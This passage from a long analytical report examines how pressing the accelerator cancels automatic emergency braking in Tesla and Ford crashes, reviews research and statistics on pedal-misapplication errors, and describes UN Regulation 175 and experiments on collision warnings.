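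The Paris crash fits this theory well, since the acceleration began just as the driver turned the wheel at under 20 km/h. Investigators also can't directly refute the theory from the log. Tesla records the pedal position after conversion, so a corrupted reading would look the same as a real press, and the car stored neither the raw sensor voltages nor the steering motor's supply voltage.

BEA-TT reasoned that if the fault were real and the driver's foot was off the accelerator, the inflated reading would have been constant, because a pedal at rest always gives the same voltage. Instead, the recorded values went from 95.6% to 100%, then to 93.6%, and later to 98.8%. The event data recorder showed a dip to 86.8% about three seconds before the first impact at the junction. A moving foot easily explains this variation, and the investigators concluded that a technical fault was "improbable".

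This is a decent argument with a gap in it. It assumes that the fault would multiply the readings by a steady amount, and a supply voltage that fluctuated might produce fluctuating errors. The evidence from the brakes is stronger, because it comes from several independent places:

- Three separate signals that would register a foot on the brake pedal stayed at or near zero until the first impacts at the junction.
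- The police camera, which had nothing to do with Tesla, filmed the brake lights coming on with AEB and then staying off for the next four seconds, while the car reached 50 km/h.
- Lifting off the accelerator would have brought in regenerative braking and lit the brake lights.
- Pressing the brake while holding the accelerator down would have cut the motor's torque to zero within a quarter of a second, and the car kept gaining speed.

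The brakes also have a mechanical path that works without electric assistance, though the driver must press harder. In approval tests at 100 km/h, a driver needed about 480 newtons of force on the pedal without assistance and 390 with it. The gendarmerie's forensic institute found that the floor mat could not have jammed either pedal.

The driver's account can therefore be true only if the accelerator failed, and the brakes, their sensors and the brake lights all failed in the same second without leaving a fault code. BEA-TT was right to reject it. BEA-TT thinks the driver's foot either never left the accelerator or slid partly under the brake pedal, which sits about 10 cm higher than the accelerator when the accelerator is fully pressed. He would then have been pushing against something hard, as he said.

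### From a correction to a runaway

The car gave the driver poor feedback just after AEB ended. Some brake pressure remained or returned, reaching 19 bar about 0.7 seconds later, and BEA-TT couldn't explain why. This pressure limited the car's acceleration to 1 m/s² for a second, so the driver would have felt the gentle recovery he had been hoping for. The acceleration then jumped to about 3.5 m/s².

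He seems to have responded as he usually did in this car, by easing his foot up a little. In normal driving that works well. Between 30 and 80 km/h, going from 30% to 35% of pedal travel adds 40% to the motor's torque, so small movements have large effects. Near the floor, where the motor already gives full torque, moving the pedal between 93% and 100% changes nothing. (Why drivers in this position keep pressing for so long is a question for the research on pedal errors.)

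About five seconds in, he steered at the plastic bollards beside the cycle path, hoping that AEB would detect them and stop the car. But this car's AEB was unavailable for eight seconds after the intervention had ended, so it did not brake, and he turned into the cycle path to avoid the car in front. The system was working again by the time he came up behind the cyclist, but it neither warned nor braked. The accelerator was near the floor, so the condition for cancelling any braking was already met.

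The English summary, BEA-TT's *Technical inquiry report on the electric vehicle accident*, attributes the accident mainly to the driver's failure to understand that he was pressing the accelerator instead of the brake. This accurately describes the runaway, but not the earlier press that cancelled AEB. According to the investigators' reconstruction, the driver wanted to keep moving at that moment, so the accelerator was the correct pedal. AEB had responded to a false danger, and the override worked as intended. Pressing the accelerator became a pedal error a few seconds later, when he wanted to stop.

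The two stages have different remedies. BEA-TT points out that the car would have stopped in the avenue d'Ivry if it had not released its brakes, and the bureau recommended removing the accelerator override. Limiting the motor's power for a few seconds after the brakes released would also have interrupted the sequence of events, since the car was moving at only 8.5 km/h with about 15 metres clear ahead.

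### What one pedal reading per second leaves open

Tesla's log records continuous quantities such as pedal position once a second, and on/off events such as AEB activation whenever they change. The exact times in the table are therefore reliable for AEB but much less informative about when the driver moved the pedal. The pedal was at 28.8% at 43.582 seconds and 95.6% at 44.591 seconds, with no readings in between. The driver may have stamped on it in a tenth of a second or pushed it down steadily over most of that second, and he may have started before AEB did. The log doesn't show how fast he pressed the pedal, which might have hinted at what he intended.

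To guard against this, the log was also meant to store the highest pedal position reached in each one-second period, with one value for each of the two sensors. But Tesla records these values only when they change, and the log contains none for a 25-second period that covers nearly all of the acceleration and all the impacts. The record of the pedal position itself has two gaps of about four seconds. Tesla says the values stayed the same. BEA-TT accepted this with some discomfort, because a blank entry could equally mean that the recording had failed.

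The driver can't have released the pedal for long during the gaps in the log, because the car would have slowed, and its speed kept rising. Shorter releases could have gone unrecorded. The event data recorder took ten readings a second, so it caught the dip that the log had missed. But it covers only the five seconds before an impact, when little was in doubt. The outcome was decided about 20 seconds before the impact, when the car braked automatically, and only the less detailed log covers that moment.

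### Saratoga, 2020

In a 2020 crash in Saratoga, California, automatic emergency braking cut the car's speed from about 72 to 53 mph (116 to 85 km/h) while the driver pressed the accelerator to 95%. The driver then accelerated past 110 mph (177 km/h).

As in Paris, the driver pressed the accelerator nearly to the floor while the car was braking, and the car then went much faster than it had been going before the intervention. But the braking here lasted longer. Losing 19 mph takes nearly a second even at 9 m/s², about three times as long as the whole Paris intervention. A driver has time to feel braking of that length and respond to it, so the objection that the foot must already have been moving is much weaker in this case.

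AEB had also achieved more here. Slowing the car from 72 to 53 mph removed nearly half of its kinetic energy, which rises with the square of speed. At 110 mph the car had more than twice the energy it had before AEB braked. Accelerating from 53 to 110 mph takes over six seconds at a steady 4 m/s², far too long to be explained by a reflex or a jolt. The driver therefore either wanted to go fast or believed the accelerator was the brake, and the recorded speeds fit both explanations. Deliberate speeding is more plausible at 72 mph than it was at 18 km/h in a narrow street with pedestrians.

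### Key Largo and Katy: pressing through Level 2

In the Paris crash the driver was controlling the speed himself, while in two other crashes a Level 2 system was controlling it until the driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator.

In April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, the driver of a Tesla Model S dropped his phone and reached down for it while Autopilot, the car's Level 2 system, was switched on. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Nobody suggests that he pressed the pedal to correct a false alarm. The car went through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her companion.

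The case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, went to trial in Miami. Tesla argued that the driver alone was responsible because he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator. In August 2025 the jury assigned him 67% of the responsibility and Tesla 33%, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict shows that a jury can hold a manufacturer partly responsible even when the driver pressed the accelerator, but it is not an engineering finding that a different response to the pedal would have prevented the crash.

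The second crash happened in June 2026 in Katy, Texas. A 2025 Tesla Model 3 jumped a kerb on a residential street, crossed a lawn and broke through the brick wall of a house, killing a 76-year-old woman in her front room. The driver told police that he had been using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable Level 2 system. The Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, concluded in July that he had overridden the system by pushing hard on the accelerator. The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* adds that he had pressed the pedal all the way down and that the car was travelling at more than 113 km/h in a 48 km/h zone.

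Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) reports the driver's account that he was finishing a food delivery, turned the system on while changing the music on the touchscreen, and lost consciousness. Tests found no alcohol. He did not brake in the final minutes. Tesla's head of AI software said that the accelerator stayed down after the impact. In July prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter, and the victim's family is suing him and Tesla.

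An unconscious driver whose leg has stiffened or slumped onto the pedal, a driver who thinks he is braking and a driver who wants to go fast can all produce a reading of 100%. News reports say that he "manually overrode" the system, but the reading doesn't show that he did so deliberately. If the car started from the speed limit and accelerated about as fast as the one in Paris, it would have needed around seven seconds to reach the 73 mph that Tesla reported, though a quicker version of the car would need less. That makes a brief startle unlikely, but the other explanations remain possible. A pedal that stays down after the car has gone through a wall fits unconsciousness rather well, but people who freeze on the wrong pedal also keep it pressed.

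The Associated Press infers from the preliminary finding that the self-driving software was not to blame. The finding makes it unlikely that the software initiated the acceleration, but it does not settle whether the software should have accepted a full press of the accelerator on a residential street, at more than twice the speed limit.

None of these three accounts mentions AEB, so it is unknown whether the system warned the driver or braked in Katy. It would not be surprising if it did neither, since none of the regulatory tests uses a building as a target. If the 2025 software kept the 2021 car's thresholds, pressing the accelerator to 100% would also have cancelled any braking immediately. The car would have hit the house at about the same speed whether AEB failed to detect it or detected it and was overridden by the pedal, so only the detailed log could show which happened.

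It is also unclear how much of the Level 2 system pressing the accelerator turned off. Engadget writes that accelerating disabled Full Self-Driving. In the older Model 3, however, automatic steering stays on when the driver presses the accelerator. If the Katy car behaved the same way, software may still have been steering while the driver controlled the speed.

### Two Ford crashes without a press

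A car can fail to brake for an obstacle for reasons other than the driver pressing the accelerator, as two fatal crashes in early 2024 show (NTSB, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, 2026). In each crash, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E in the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, struck a stationary vehicle at night without slowing.

| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
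|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph (limit 70) | 72.4 mph (limit 45, in a work zone) |
| Alerts to look at the road | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Forward collision warning | No activation known; the module that logs it stored nothing | Requested in the last 0.2 seconds; may never have sounded |
| AEB | Switched on; never requested braking | Switched on; never requested braking |
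| Driver in the last 5 seconds | No braking, evasive steering or accelerator | No braking, evasive steering or accelerator |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

The alerts that did sound were for looking away from the road. BlueCruise monitors the driver with a camera and issues a visual and audible alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. The San Antonio driver received two such alerts in the half minute before the crash, and he kept glancing at the navigation screen. In the final five seconds he looked at the road for at most one second. He later told Ford that he didn't recall any alerts. Like the Paris driver, he either didn't take them in or forgot them, and in his case the car had logged the chimes.

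The camera failed to detect the Philadelphia driver's apparent distraction, which she may not have been trying to hide. It recorded her gaze as on the road for all of the last five seconds before the crash, but a still image from two seconds before the crash shows her holding what looks like a phone above the steering wheel, in line with the windscreen. NTSB also estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal threshold of 0.08.

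According to its records, the Philadelphia car's sensors were tracking a moving car at 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact. That car had just swerved around the stopped cars. For more than a second afterward, the sensors detected no vehicle in the lane. They detected the stationary Hyundai 0.4 seconds before impact, at 15 metres, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where automatic emergency braking (AEB) requires 5. The camera never registered a threat, so the detection probably came from radar alone.

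Ford told the investigators that it would not expect systems of this generation to respond to a stationary car when traveling at high speed in the dark. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow for any vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving, because signs and bridges can look like stopped cars, and braking for them would endanger the traffic behind.

The same fear of false activation justifies letting drivers override AEB. A manufacturer can design the system to brake readily and let the driver cancel its mistakes, or to brake only when the evidence is overwhelming. The Paris crash illustrates a risk of the first approach, and the Ford crashes illustrate a risk of the second. Removing the accelerator override would not have changed the San Antonio or Philadelphia crashes, because there was no braking to cancel and neither driver was pressing the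 accelerator.

NTSB concluded that if the driver in Philadelphia had kept to the posted 45 mph, the warning and automated braking would have been more likely to alert the driver earlier or make the crash less severe, because the car had done well in standard tests, which use lower speeds.

One field in the Philadelphia data records whether the driver is overriding AEB by steering or by pressing the accelerator. It reads "no override" until the moment of impact and "override" 0.2 seconds later. The most likely explanation is that the collision moved the driver's foot or the steering wheel. In Paris, the log similarly recorded a press on the brake pedal as the car hit the street furniture, which BEA-TT attributed to the force of the crash. A count of every recorded override would include both those made by drivers and those caused by the impact, which can be distinguished only by their timing.

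### How much a single crash can prove

UN Regulation 152 treats a kick-down of the accelerator as a sign of driver awareness. In a well-documented crash in Paris, a driver did something very like a kick-down without knowing that automatic emergency braking had intervened. However rare such cases are, this one shows that a kick-down isn't reliable proof of awareness.

Crash investigations can't measure how rare harmful overrides are, or their ratio to helpful ones, because investigators open a file when somebody has died or the crash has drawn attention. They don't open one when a driver presses the accelerator through a false activation and drives on safely, or when the car ignores a mistaken press in time. Even with fatal crashes, who hears about them is partly luck. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia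 crash a month later, when NTSB called.

The short recording time of event data recorders also limits these investigations. UN Regulation 160 requires them to keep only the last five seconds before a crash, the same period the Paris recorder kept, and to store pedal position twice a second. In Katy too, the driver may have started pressing the accelerator earlier than that. A study for NHTSA found that 20 seconds would be enough to explain about 90% of crashes in three common scenarios, and the agency estimated that the extra memory would cost $0.003 per vehicle. BEA-TT asks for at least 30 seconds.

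A longer recording would show when the driver's foot moved and how fast, but not why. In Paris, investigators could narrow down the reason because the driver survived, his family talked, and cameras had filmed the empty road ahead of him. In Katy, the same accelerator reading of 100% has so far supported a manslaughter charge, a claim that the driver was unconscious, and a manufacturer's defence.

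## Wrong-pedal crashes and systems that refuse the accelerator

Many drivers who press the accelerator when they mean to brake never realise it. In the 1980s, drivers of almost every make of car sold in the United States reported that their cars had accelerated at full throttle as they shifted out of Park, and that the brakes had failed at the same moment. Three federal agencies, several carmakers and some private research firms looked for a defect that could cause this and found none. In 1989 Richard Schmidt, a psychologist who studied how people control their movements, argued that these drivers had a foot on the wrong pedal.

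### How the foot misses the brake and stays down

Schmidt distinguished errors of choice, such as turning left after deciding to turn right, from errors of execution, in which a driver correctly decides to brake but the foot lands a few centimetres off. *Cars gone wild* (Schmidt and Young, 2010) again argues that the start-up crashes are errors of execution. The signals that move a leg vary slightly each time, so the path of the foot varies too, and very occasionally the foot lands on the accelerator. Schmidt's newspaper article *Braking Bad* compares this to the misses of a basketball player who makes 90% of free throws. Sitting slightly askew makes a driver more likely to miss the brake.

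Braking is so well practised that drivers stop paying attention to the foot once it starts moving. People often notice an error of choice because what they did differs from what they wanted to do. After an error of execution, the driver remembers deciding to brake and has no reason to doubt that the foot is on the brake until the car surges.

To a driver who is sure their foot is on the brake, the surge feels like brake failure, so they press harder. The car then goes faster, and the driver presses harder still. In the start-up cases this lasted for up to 12 seconds. Schmidt blames panic for drivers' failure to work out what is wrong, and notes that drivers in this state rarely switch off the ignition, shift to neutral or use the parking brake. But panic isn't needed to explain why they press harder, since a calm driver with the same mistaken belief would do so too, at least at first.

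Jonas, Crump and colleagues found event recorder data for four suspected pedal errors in a US crash survey (*Variability in Circumstances Underlying Pedal Errors*, 2018). In all four, the driver had a foot on the accelerator but believed it was on the brake.

Better evidence comes from a change to the cars. Manufacturers added an interlock that holds the gear lever in Park until the driver presses the brake. If an electrical fault had been opening the throttle, this should have made little difference. Schmidt and Young report that start-up cases fell by about 60%, which is hard to explain unless many of the drivers had been pressing the wrong pedal. (Publicity about the problem also faded over those years, so the interlock may not deserve all the credit.)

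### How often it happens, where and to whom

The interlock can't help once the car is in gear, which is when most recorded pedal errors happen. Schmidt and Young searched North Carolina police reports from 1979 to 1995 and found 3,740 crashes that the narrative attributed to a pedal error. Only 279 of these happened while the driver was parking. Another 39 crashes fitted the classic start-up pattern, and none of those drivers blamed themselves.

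Of the 3,461 crashes that happened while driving, the foot slipped off the brake in 2,640 and went straight to the wrong pedal in 821. Slips were especially common in cars that had been standing still. In turns, the foot went straight to the wrong pedal more often than it slipped (134 crashes to 97), perhaps because turning the wheel shifts the driver's body and changes where the foot lands, which would fit Schmidt's theory of bad aim. Schmidt and Young classed 85% of these crashes as unhurried, which suggests that the error can happen without an emergency, although police officers may have left hurry out of some reports.

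These figures cover drivers who knew they had pressed the wrong pedal, or whose mistake was obvious to the police. Schmidt and Young go much further, suggesting that essentially all reports of unintended acceleration might be pedal errors. The figures can't settle whether that is true of crashes in which the driver denies a mistake.

Estimates of how common pedal errors are vary widely. In *Pedal Application Errors*, a report for NHTSA, Lococo, Staplin and colleagues (2012) estimate about 15 crashes a month nationwide and warn that this may be too low. It must be too low, because their own North Carolina data include 2,399 drivers in such crashes over five years, or about 40 a month in that state alone.

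Event recorders show pedal error in a higher share of crashes than police reports do. In *Identifying Pedal Misapplication Behavior using Event Data Recorders*, Smith, Sherony and colleagues looked for hard presses of the accelerator shortly before a crash. They found evidence of pedal error in 4.6% of events, weighted to represent crashes nationally, compared with the earlier estimate of 0.2%. A companion paper with the same title (2022) puts the share at 4.3% for crashes from 1997 to 2015.

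| Source | What counts as a pedal error | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Young | Police narrative attributes the crash to one, North Carolina, 1979–1995 | Under 0.4% of crashes |
| Lococo and colleagues | Police record of one, North Carolina, 2004–2008 | About 0.1% of drivers in crashes |
| Smith and colleagues | Hard accelerator press before a crash, US recorder data | 4.6% of weighted events |

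The recorder studies don't depend on drivers admitting a mistake, but they have to infer intention from how hard the driver pressed the pedal. They assume that a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake will press it harder than in normal driving. To reduce false matches, Smith and colleagues excluded crashes that began from a full stop or at junctions, where drivers often have good reason to accelerate hard. This method could still misclassify a crash as a pedal error if the driver floored the accelerator on purpose, and it would miss errors in which the driver pressed the wrong pedal gently.

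The method also works only in hindsight. Every event in the data ended in a crash, so the studies can't show what share of all hard presses are mistakes. A system that decides whether to refuse the accelerator would need that share, but recorders don't keep data on the many hard presses that end safely.

In more than half of the cases that Smith and colleagues found, the time to collision was under 2 seconds when the error began. Long runaways like the one in Paris are therefore unusual, and most of these drivers had little chance to notice and correct the error. More than a quarter pressed the accelerator to at least 99%. More than an eighth pressed both pedals at once, and a foot landing across the two explains this better than a driver choosing the wrong one.

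Lococo and colleagues found that drivers aged 16 to 20 and those 76 and older were over-represented in wrong-pedal crashes, and that almost two-thirds of the drivers were women. *Kinematic and Electrophysiological Characteristics of Pedal Operation by Elderly Drivers* reports that in Japan in 2018, pedal error accounted for 7.8% of fatal collisions among drivers over 75 and 0.6% among younger ones. These are shares of each group's fatal collisions, so the 13-fold difference doesn't measure how much more likely older drivers are to press the wrong pedal. According to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*, older drivers in Japan are eight times as likely as younger ones to do so.

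The Japanese study attributes little of this to failing cognition, because moving a foot between pedals is simple and drivers over 75 must pass a cognitive test. TRL's *Pedal Misapplication Study*, a British review, does list cognitive impairment as a risk factor, along with short stature, poor foot position and a small difference in height between the pedals. Both can be right if ageing muscles make the foot miss the brake and slower thinking delays the correction. Hasegawa, Kimura and Takeda (2020) point out in *Age-related differences in correction behavior for unintended acceleration* that a quick correction may prevent a death even after the foot has missed.

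### NHTSA's reviews of sudden acceleration in Teslas

Tesla drivers revived the argument of the 1980s, this time with detailed logs. NHTSA's first review followed a petition from Brian Sparks, an investor who had bet against Tesla's shares, and ended in 2021 without finding a defect. The review, which BEA-TT cites, covered about 200 crashes, and nearly every recorded accelerator position was 85% or more.

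This is strong evidence against the claim that the cars accelerated while their drivers were braking, provided that the recorded pedal position is right. In 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether it is.

EVXL's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Unintended Acceleration Petition* reports that NHTSA rejected another petition in 2026. Costas Lakafossis, an accident investigator in Greece, had filed it in March 2023, asking for a recall of every Tesla built since 2013, more than 2.2 million vehicles. He argued that regenerative braking lets people drive almost entirely with the accelerator, and that this habit leads them to press it when they urgently need the brake. He wanted cars to require drivers to press the brake before completing a stop or shifting into reverse, and to take their foot off the pedals from time to time.

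NHTSA found few incidents that could be connected to this theory, and in each one the car had followed the driver's inputs. The agency saw no evidence that the proposed interlock would have prevented any of them, and noted that many manufacturers sell cars with one-pedal driving.

Pedal data can show whether a car is faulty, but Lakafossis was proposing a fault in drivers' habits. EVXL, a trade site, misses this difference when it treats the 2021 and 2026 decisions as two rejections of the same theory. If Lakafossis were right, the logs would show drivers pressing the accelerator by mistake and the car responding correctly, which is what NHTSA found. The denial is reasonable as a decision about defects, but it provides little evidence about whether one-pedal driving makes the error more likely.

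### Does one-pedal driving make the error more likely?

The hypothesis has two versions. In Lakafossis's version, drivers lose the habit of moving to the brake. In BEA-TT's account of the Paris crash, the driver mistook automatic braking for regenerative braking and pressed the accelerator, which would normally have corrected it.

BEA-TT had some reason to suspect a wider problem. After the crash, the driver's taxi company took its 37 Model 3s off the road and had an independent expert examine several of them. He found no fault, but concluded that drivers needed training for this car. BEA-TT's *Tableau présentant le suivi de la mise en œuvre des recommandations*, a table tracking responses to its recommendations, also lists one from 2023, made after a minibus crash in Paris. It asked for bus and minibus drivers to be taught the risks of regenerative braking controlled by the accelerator.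 The training body AFTRAL agreed to add material on this, and said that the ordinary brake remains the right one for a very hard stop.

A recommendation to train drivers doesn't measure risk, though. The Paris case supports BEA-TT's version only as an after-the-fact explanation of one man's behaviour. Panic could have caused the same long runaway in any powerful automatic car.

Lakafossis's version has some indirect support. *Electric Bus Pedal Misapplication Detection Based on Phase Space Reconstruction Method* describes an experiment in which people took breaks from a pedal task to do something else, and longer breaks led to worse pedal errors. But a one-pedal driver keeps using the accelerator and takes a break only from the brake, so the experiment seems closer to a long stretch of driving on adaptive cruise control with both feet on the floor.

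However, one-pedal driving could reduce the total number of pedal errors even if it makes each attempt to brake riskier. On Schmidt's account, every movement toward the brake carries a small chance of missing it, and a driver who slows mostly by lifting off the accelerator makes far fewer of these movements. Lifting off also slows a one-pedal car more strongly than a conventional one, which helps a driver who notices that they have pressed the wrong pedal.

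EVXL's writer argues that if the problem were real, a fleet of 2.2 million cars would have revealed it by now, which would be true of a large effect if someone were counting. To detect a modest one, researchers would need to compare pedal-error crashes per kilometre for similar drivers using strong and weak regenerative braking. They would have to allow for how long each person had owned the car, because Human Kinetics' *The Farmers Market*, a textbook case study, notes that Schmidt's start-up crashes often involved drivers unused to the vehicle. They would also have to separate the chance of an error from its consequences, because a brief mistake causes a worse crash in a fast electric car. None of the investigations described here made that comparison, so the hypothesis remains plausible and untested.

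### What UN Regulation 175 requires

In 2022, Japan proposed to the UN's vehicle regulators that cars limit their acceleration when a driver fully presses the accelerator toward an obstacle. The UN calls this acceleration control for pedal error (ACPE). When regulators first discussed it, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the American expert asked for evidence on costs and benefits, and the French expert asked about false positives. The resulting rule, UN Regulation 175, came into force on 23 June 2025, and the UN treaty record lists 59 parties.

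Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) summarises the current requirements in *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要* (2026). In the test, the car is stationary with an obstacle 1.0 or 1.5 metres away, and the tester presses the accelerator all the way down. The car passes if it doesn't hit the obstacle, or if its impact speed is both no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% lower than its speed would have been with no obstacle there.

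A 30% cut in speed is larger than it sounds. Over a fixed distance from rest, speed rises with the square root of acceleration:

speed at impact = √(2 × acceleration × distance)

To arrive at 70% of the speed, a car can have only 0.7², or 49%, of its normal average acceleration. The Paris Model 3 could manage about 4.2 m/s² by the estimate given earlier, so these would be its limits:

| Distance to obstacle | Time to reach it at full power | Speed at full power | Highest speed that passes |
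|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.7 s | 10.4 km/h | 7.3 km/h |
| 1.5 m | 0.8 s | 12.8 km/h | 8.0 km/h |

At both distances the car would reach the obstacle in under a second, before most drivers could notice and correct the error. The rule does not specify how the car must be slowed, so a manufacturer can cut the motor's power, apply the brakes or do both.

The 2025 amendments, known as the 01 series, came into force on 11 January 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Entry into force* (2026). They added vans and light trucks, which the carmakers' association OICA opposed, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R175* (2025). They also added a test in which the car creeps forward, as an automatic does when the driver releases the brake. The car must either avoid the obstacle or start limiting its acceleration by the moment of impact, but the test doesn't require a set reduction in speed. MLIT's announcement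 of the change, *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置の基準を強化します！* (2026), lists pedestrians as a new kind of obstacle alongside vehicles and walls.

The system must give a visual warning. It may switch off under certain conditions, but the car must then show the driver that it is off, and the regulation also governs how it comes back on. MLIT's summary lists no equivalent of the kick-down for a driver who wants to override the system during an intervention. A full press could hardly serve as one, because the test uses that movement to represent the error.

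It is harder to specify which presses short of the floor should count as mistakes. *Research on Pedal Operation Characteristics for Detecting Pedal Misapplication* uses a driving simulator to compare how fast and how forcefully people press each pedal in normal driving. If people stamp on the brake in a way that they almost never press the accelerator, software could treat that movement on the accelerator as a mistake. South Korea's vehicle testing institute is collecting similar data from elderly drivers but expects no results in 2026, GlobalAutoRegs reports. It is also studying pedal speeds in nine real crashes.

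Japan is making the system compulsory in cars and light trucks without a clutch pedal. Its first mandate covered new car models from September 2028 and imported ones from September 2029. The tougher version, which also covers creeping and pedestrians, applies to new models from September 2030 and to models already in production from September 2032. South Korea has proposed a mandate for cars from January 2029 and for vans and light trucks a year later, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Mandatory Pedal Misoperation Prevention Devices for New Cars Starting in 2029*.

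### Fourteen recorded crashes compared with the test

Canadian researchers checked the regulation against 14 real pedal-error crashes for which they had recorder data. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they told the UN working group in November 2025 that only a few of the crashes would have triggered a system built to the regulation. By July 2026 the count was zero, according to Transport Canada's *ACPE* (2026).

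The sample is small, and the way it was gathered biases it against the regulation. Recorders save data only when an impact is hard enough, so they may miss a car that bumps a shop wall at 8 km/h, which is the kind of crash the test imitates. Cars can also do more than the regulation requires. Transport Canada tested a 2025 Tesla Model 3, Subaru Forester and Toyota Crown Signia using the UN procedure and recreations of six of the real crashes.

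Still, zero out of 14 is a poor result for a rule about pedal errors, and it is consistent with the older evidence from North Carolina, where most of the crashes happened away from parking. The rule also would not have covered the Paris crash, because the car was moving and the nearest vehicle ahead was far beyond the test distances. Transport Canada proposes research on obstacles more than 1.5 metres away, how fast and how far drivers press the pedal, and how walls appear to radar.

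Nobody can yet measure how Regulation 175 affects the number of crashes, because no vehicle had received approval under it by May 2026. Manufacturers already sell similar systems that use sonar, cameras or radar, but their performance isn't directly comparable with the UN test. The closest available measurement is the 60% drop that followed the gear interlock, which also kept the car from moving until the driver's foot was on the brake.

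### A full press under the two regulations

Regulation 152 allows a kick-down to cancel emergency braking. In the Regulation 175 test, a full press of the accelerator toward an obstacle counts as an error, and the car must resist it. A manufacturer could build both responses into one car, which would let a full press override emergency braking at 50 km/h but resist the same press from a standstill.

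The likely consequences of a wrong intervention explain more of the difference than the presence of an obstacle does, because AEB also brakes for something its sensors have detected. A parked car that wrongly refuses to accelerate usually stays where it is, whereas a car that wrongly keeps braking on a motorway may stop in front of a lorry. A driver also has few good reasons to floor the accelerator with a wall a metre away, but the driver of a moving car may be steering around the obstacle or overriding a false activation.

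This reasoning weakens as regulators extend the system to greater distances and higher speeds. In September 2026 the working group discussed unwarranted interventions at intersections and railway crossings, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (GTR)* (2026). A driver trapped between the barriers of a railway crossing may need to accelerate through one, and a system that detects a barrier and a floored pedal could mistake this for a pedal error.

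At present, AEB is the only possible safeguard for a driver who presses the wrong pedal at ordinary road speeds, and in a car with thresholds like Tesla's the mistaken press cancels it. Japan's safety rating programme is working on a test of systems that suppress acceleration in this situation. According to MLIT's plan for the test, *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置［走行中］シナリオの試験・評価方法の策定について*, pedal-error crashes in moving cars occur across a wide range of speeds and appear to cause large losses. Testers would measure the car's speed with the system off and then on, and rate the difference. The first ratings could come in fiscal 2027.

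## Experiments on loud warnings

A car's loud warning might cause some pedal errors by startling the driver into pressing the accelerator, which cancels the automated braking. This explanation combines three claims that need separate evidence: that louder or more urgent warnings make drivers brake sooner, that sudden loud sounds startle people and briefly impair them, and that startled drivers press the wrong pedal or press harder. Experiments give little support for making warnings louder. They clearly show that very loud sounds startle people, but mostly at levels above those of car warnings. Hardly any experiments have tested what startled drivers do with the pedals.

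### An earlier warning helps more than a louder one

In the largest of these simulator experiments, 120 drivers followed a car that suddenly braked (Lee, McGehee and colleagues, 2002, *Driver distraction, warning algorithm parameters, and driver response to imminent rear-end collisions*). The researchers told the drivers they were there to judge the simulator's realism, so the first emergency came as a surprise. Now and then a voice asked the drivers to press a button near the mirror and count how often the digit 4 appeared on a display there. Twice, pressing the button also made the car ahead brake. One group received a warning an average of 0.15 seconds after the braking began, another after 1.3 seconds, and a third received none.

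| | No warning | Late warning | Early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies that ended in a collision | 45.5% | 22.5% | 8.8% |
| Time until the driver released the accelerator | 2.21 s | 2.10 s | 1.35 s |
| Time from first touching the brake to braking hardest | 1.42 s | 1.74 s | 1.91 s |

The early warning worked by getting drivers to release the accelerator sooner. It didn't speed up their movement to the brake pedal, and they braked more gradually because they had time to. The late warning halved the collisions but hardly changed the average release time. It seems to have helped mainly the slowest drivers. Of the 34 emergencies in which drivers reacted slowest, releasing the accelerator after about 3 seconds, 24 had no warning and only 7 had a late one.

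Early warnings also helped drivers who weren't distracted. In a second experiment, these drivers collided in 14.2% of emergencies without a warning and in 0.7% with an early one.

Lee and colleagues then tested volume by giving 40 more drivers, distracted and surprised in the same way, a warning either 10 decibels quieter or louder than the original 74.8. Drivers released the accelerator 0.85 seconds after the quietest warning, 1.36 seconds after the middle one and 1.02 seconds after the loudest. These differences were statistically significant, but loudness can't explain why drivers responded most slowly to the middle volume, and volume had no systematic effect on any other measure. With only 20 drivers at each new volume, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, though a large one is unlikely.

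Lee and colleagues conclude that a warning does little except return the driver's attention to the road, and that the driver then responds to the scene ahead. They also infer that making a warning more urgent in other ways would achieve little. That is a bigger step, since they changed none of the five features that NHTSA research later found mainly responsible for how urgent a warning sounds: its pitch, its harmonics, the length of its pulses, the gap between bursts, and how much of the time it spends at its peak.

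Wording and volume may also interact. In another simulator experiment, thirty drivers met five unexpected hazards and heard either no alarm or the word "Notice" or "Danger" at 70 or 85 decibels. Crashes fell significantly with "Danger" at 70 decibels and "Notice" at 85, but not with "Danger" at 85 or "Notice" at 70. This is weak evidence that the loud "Danger" was too alarming. If each driver heard each alarm once, as the design implies, every result rests on about thirty events, and the drivers must have expected trouble by the fifth hazard.

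The type of sound makes a clearer difference. Gray (2011), in *Looming auditory collision warnings for driving*, had 20 drivers respond to seven warnings, including a car horn and "looming" sounds, which grew louder like an approaching object. The volume of a looming sound can carry information about time to collision. In open air, a steady source gets about 6 decibels louder each time its distance halves, so at a constant closing speed the level rises by about 6 decibels as the time to collision falls from 2 seconds to 1, and by another 6 as it falls to half a second.

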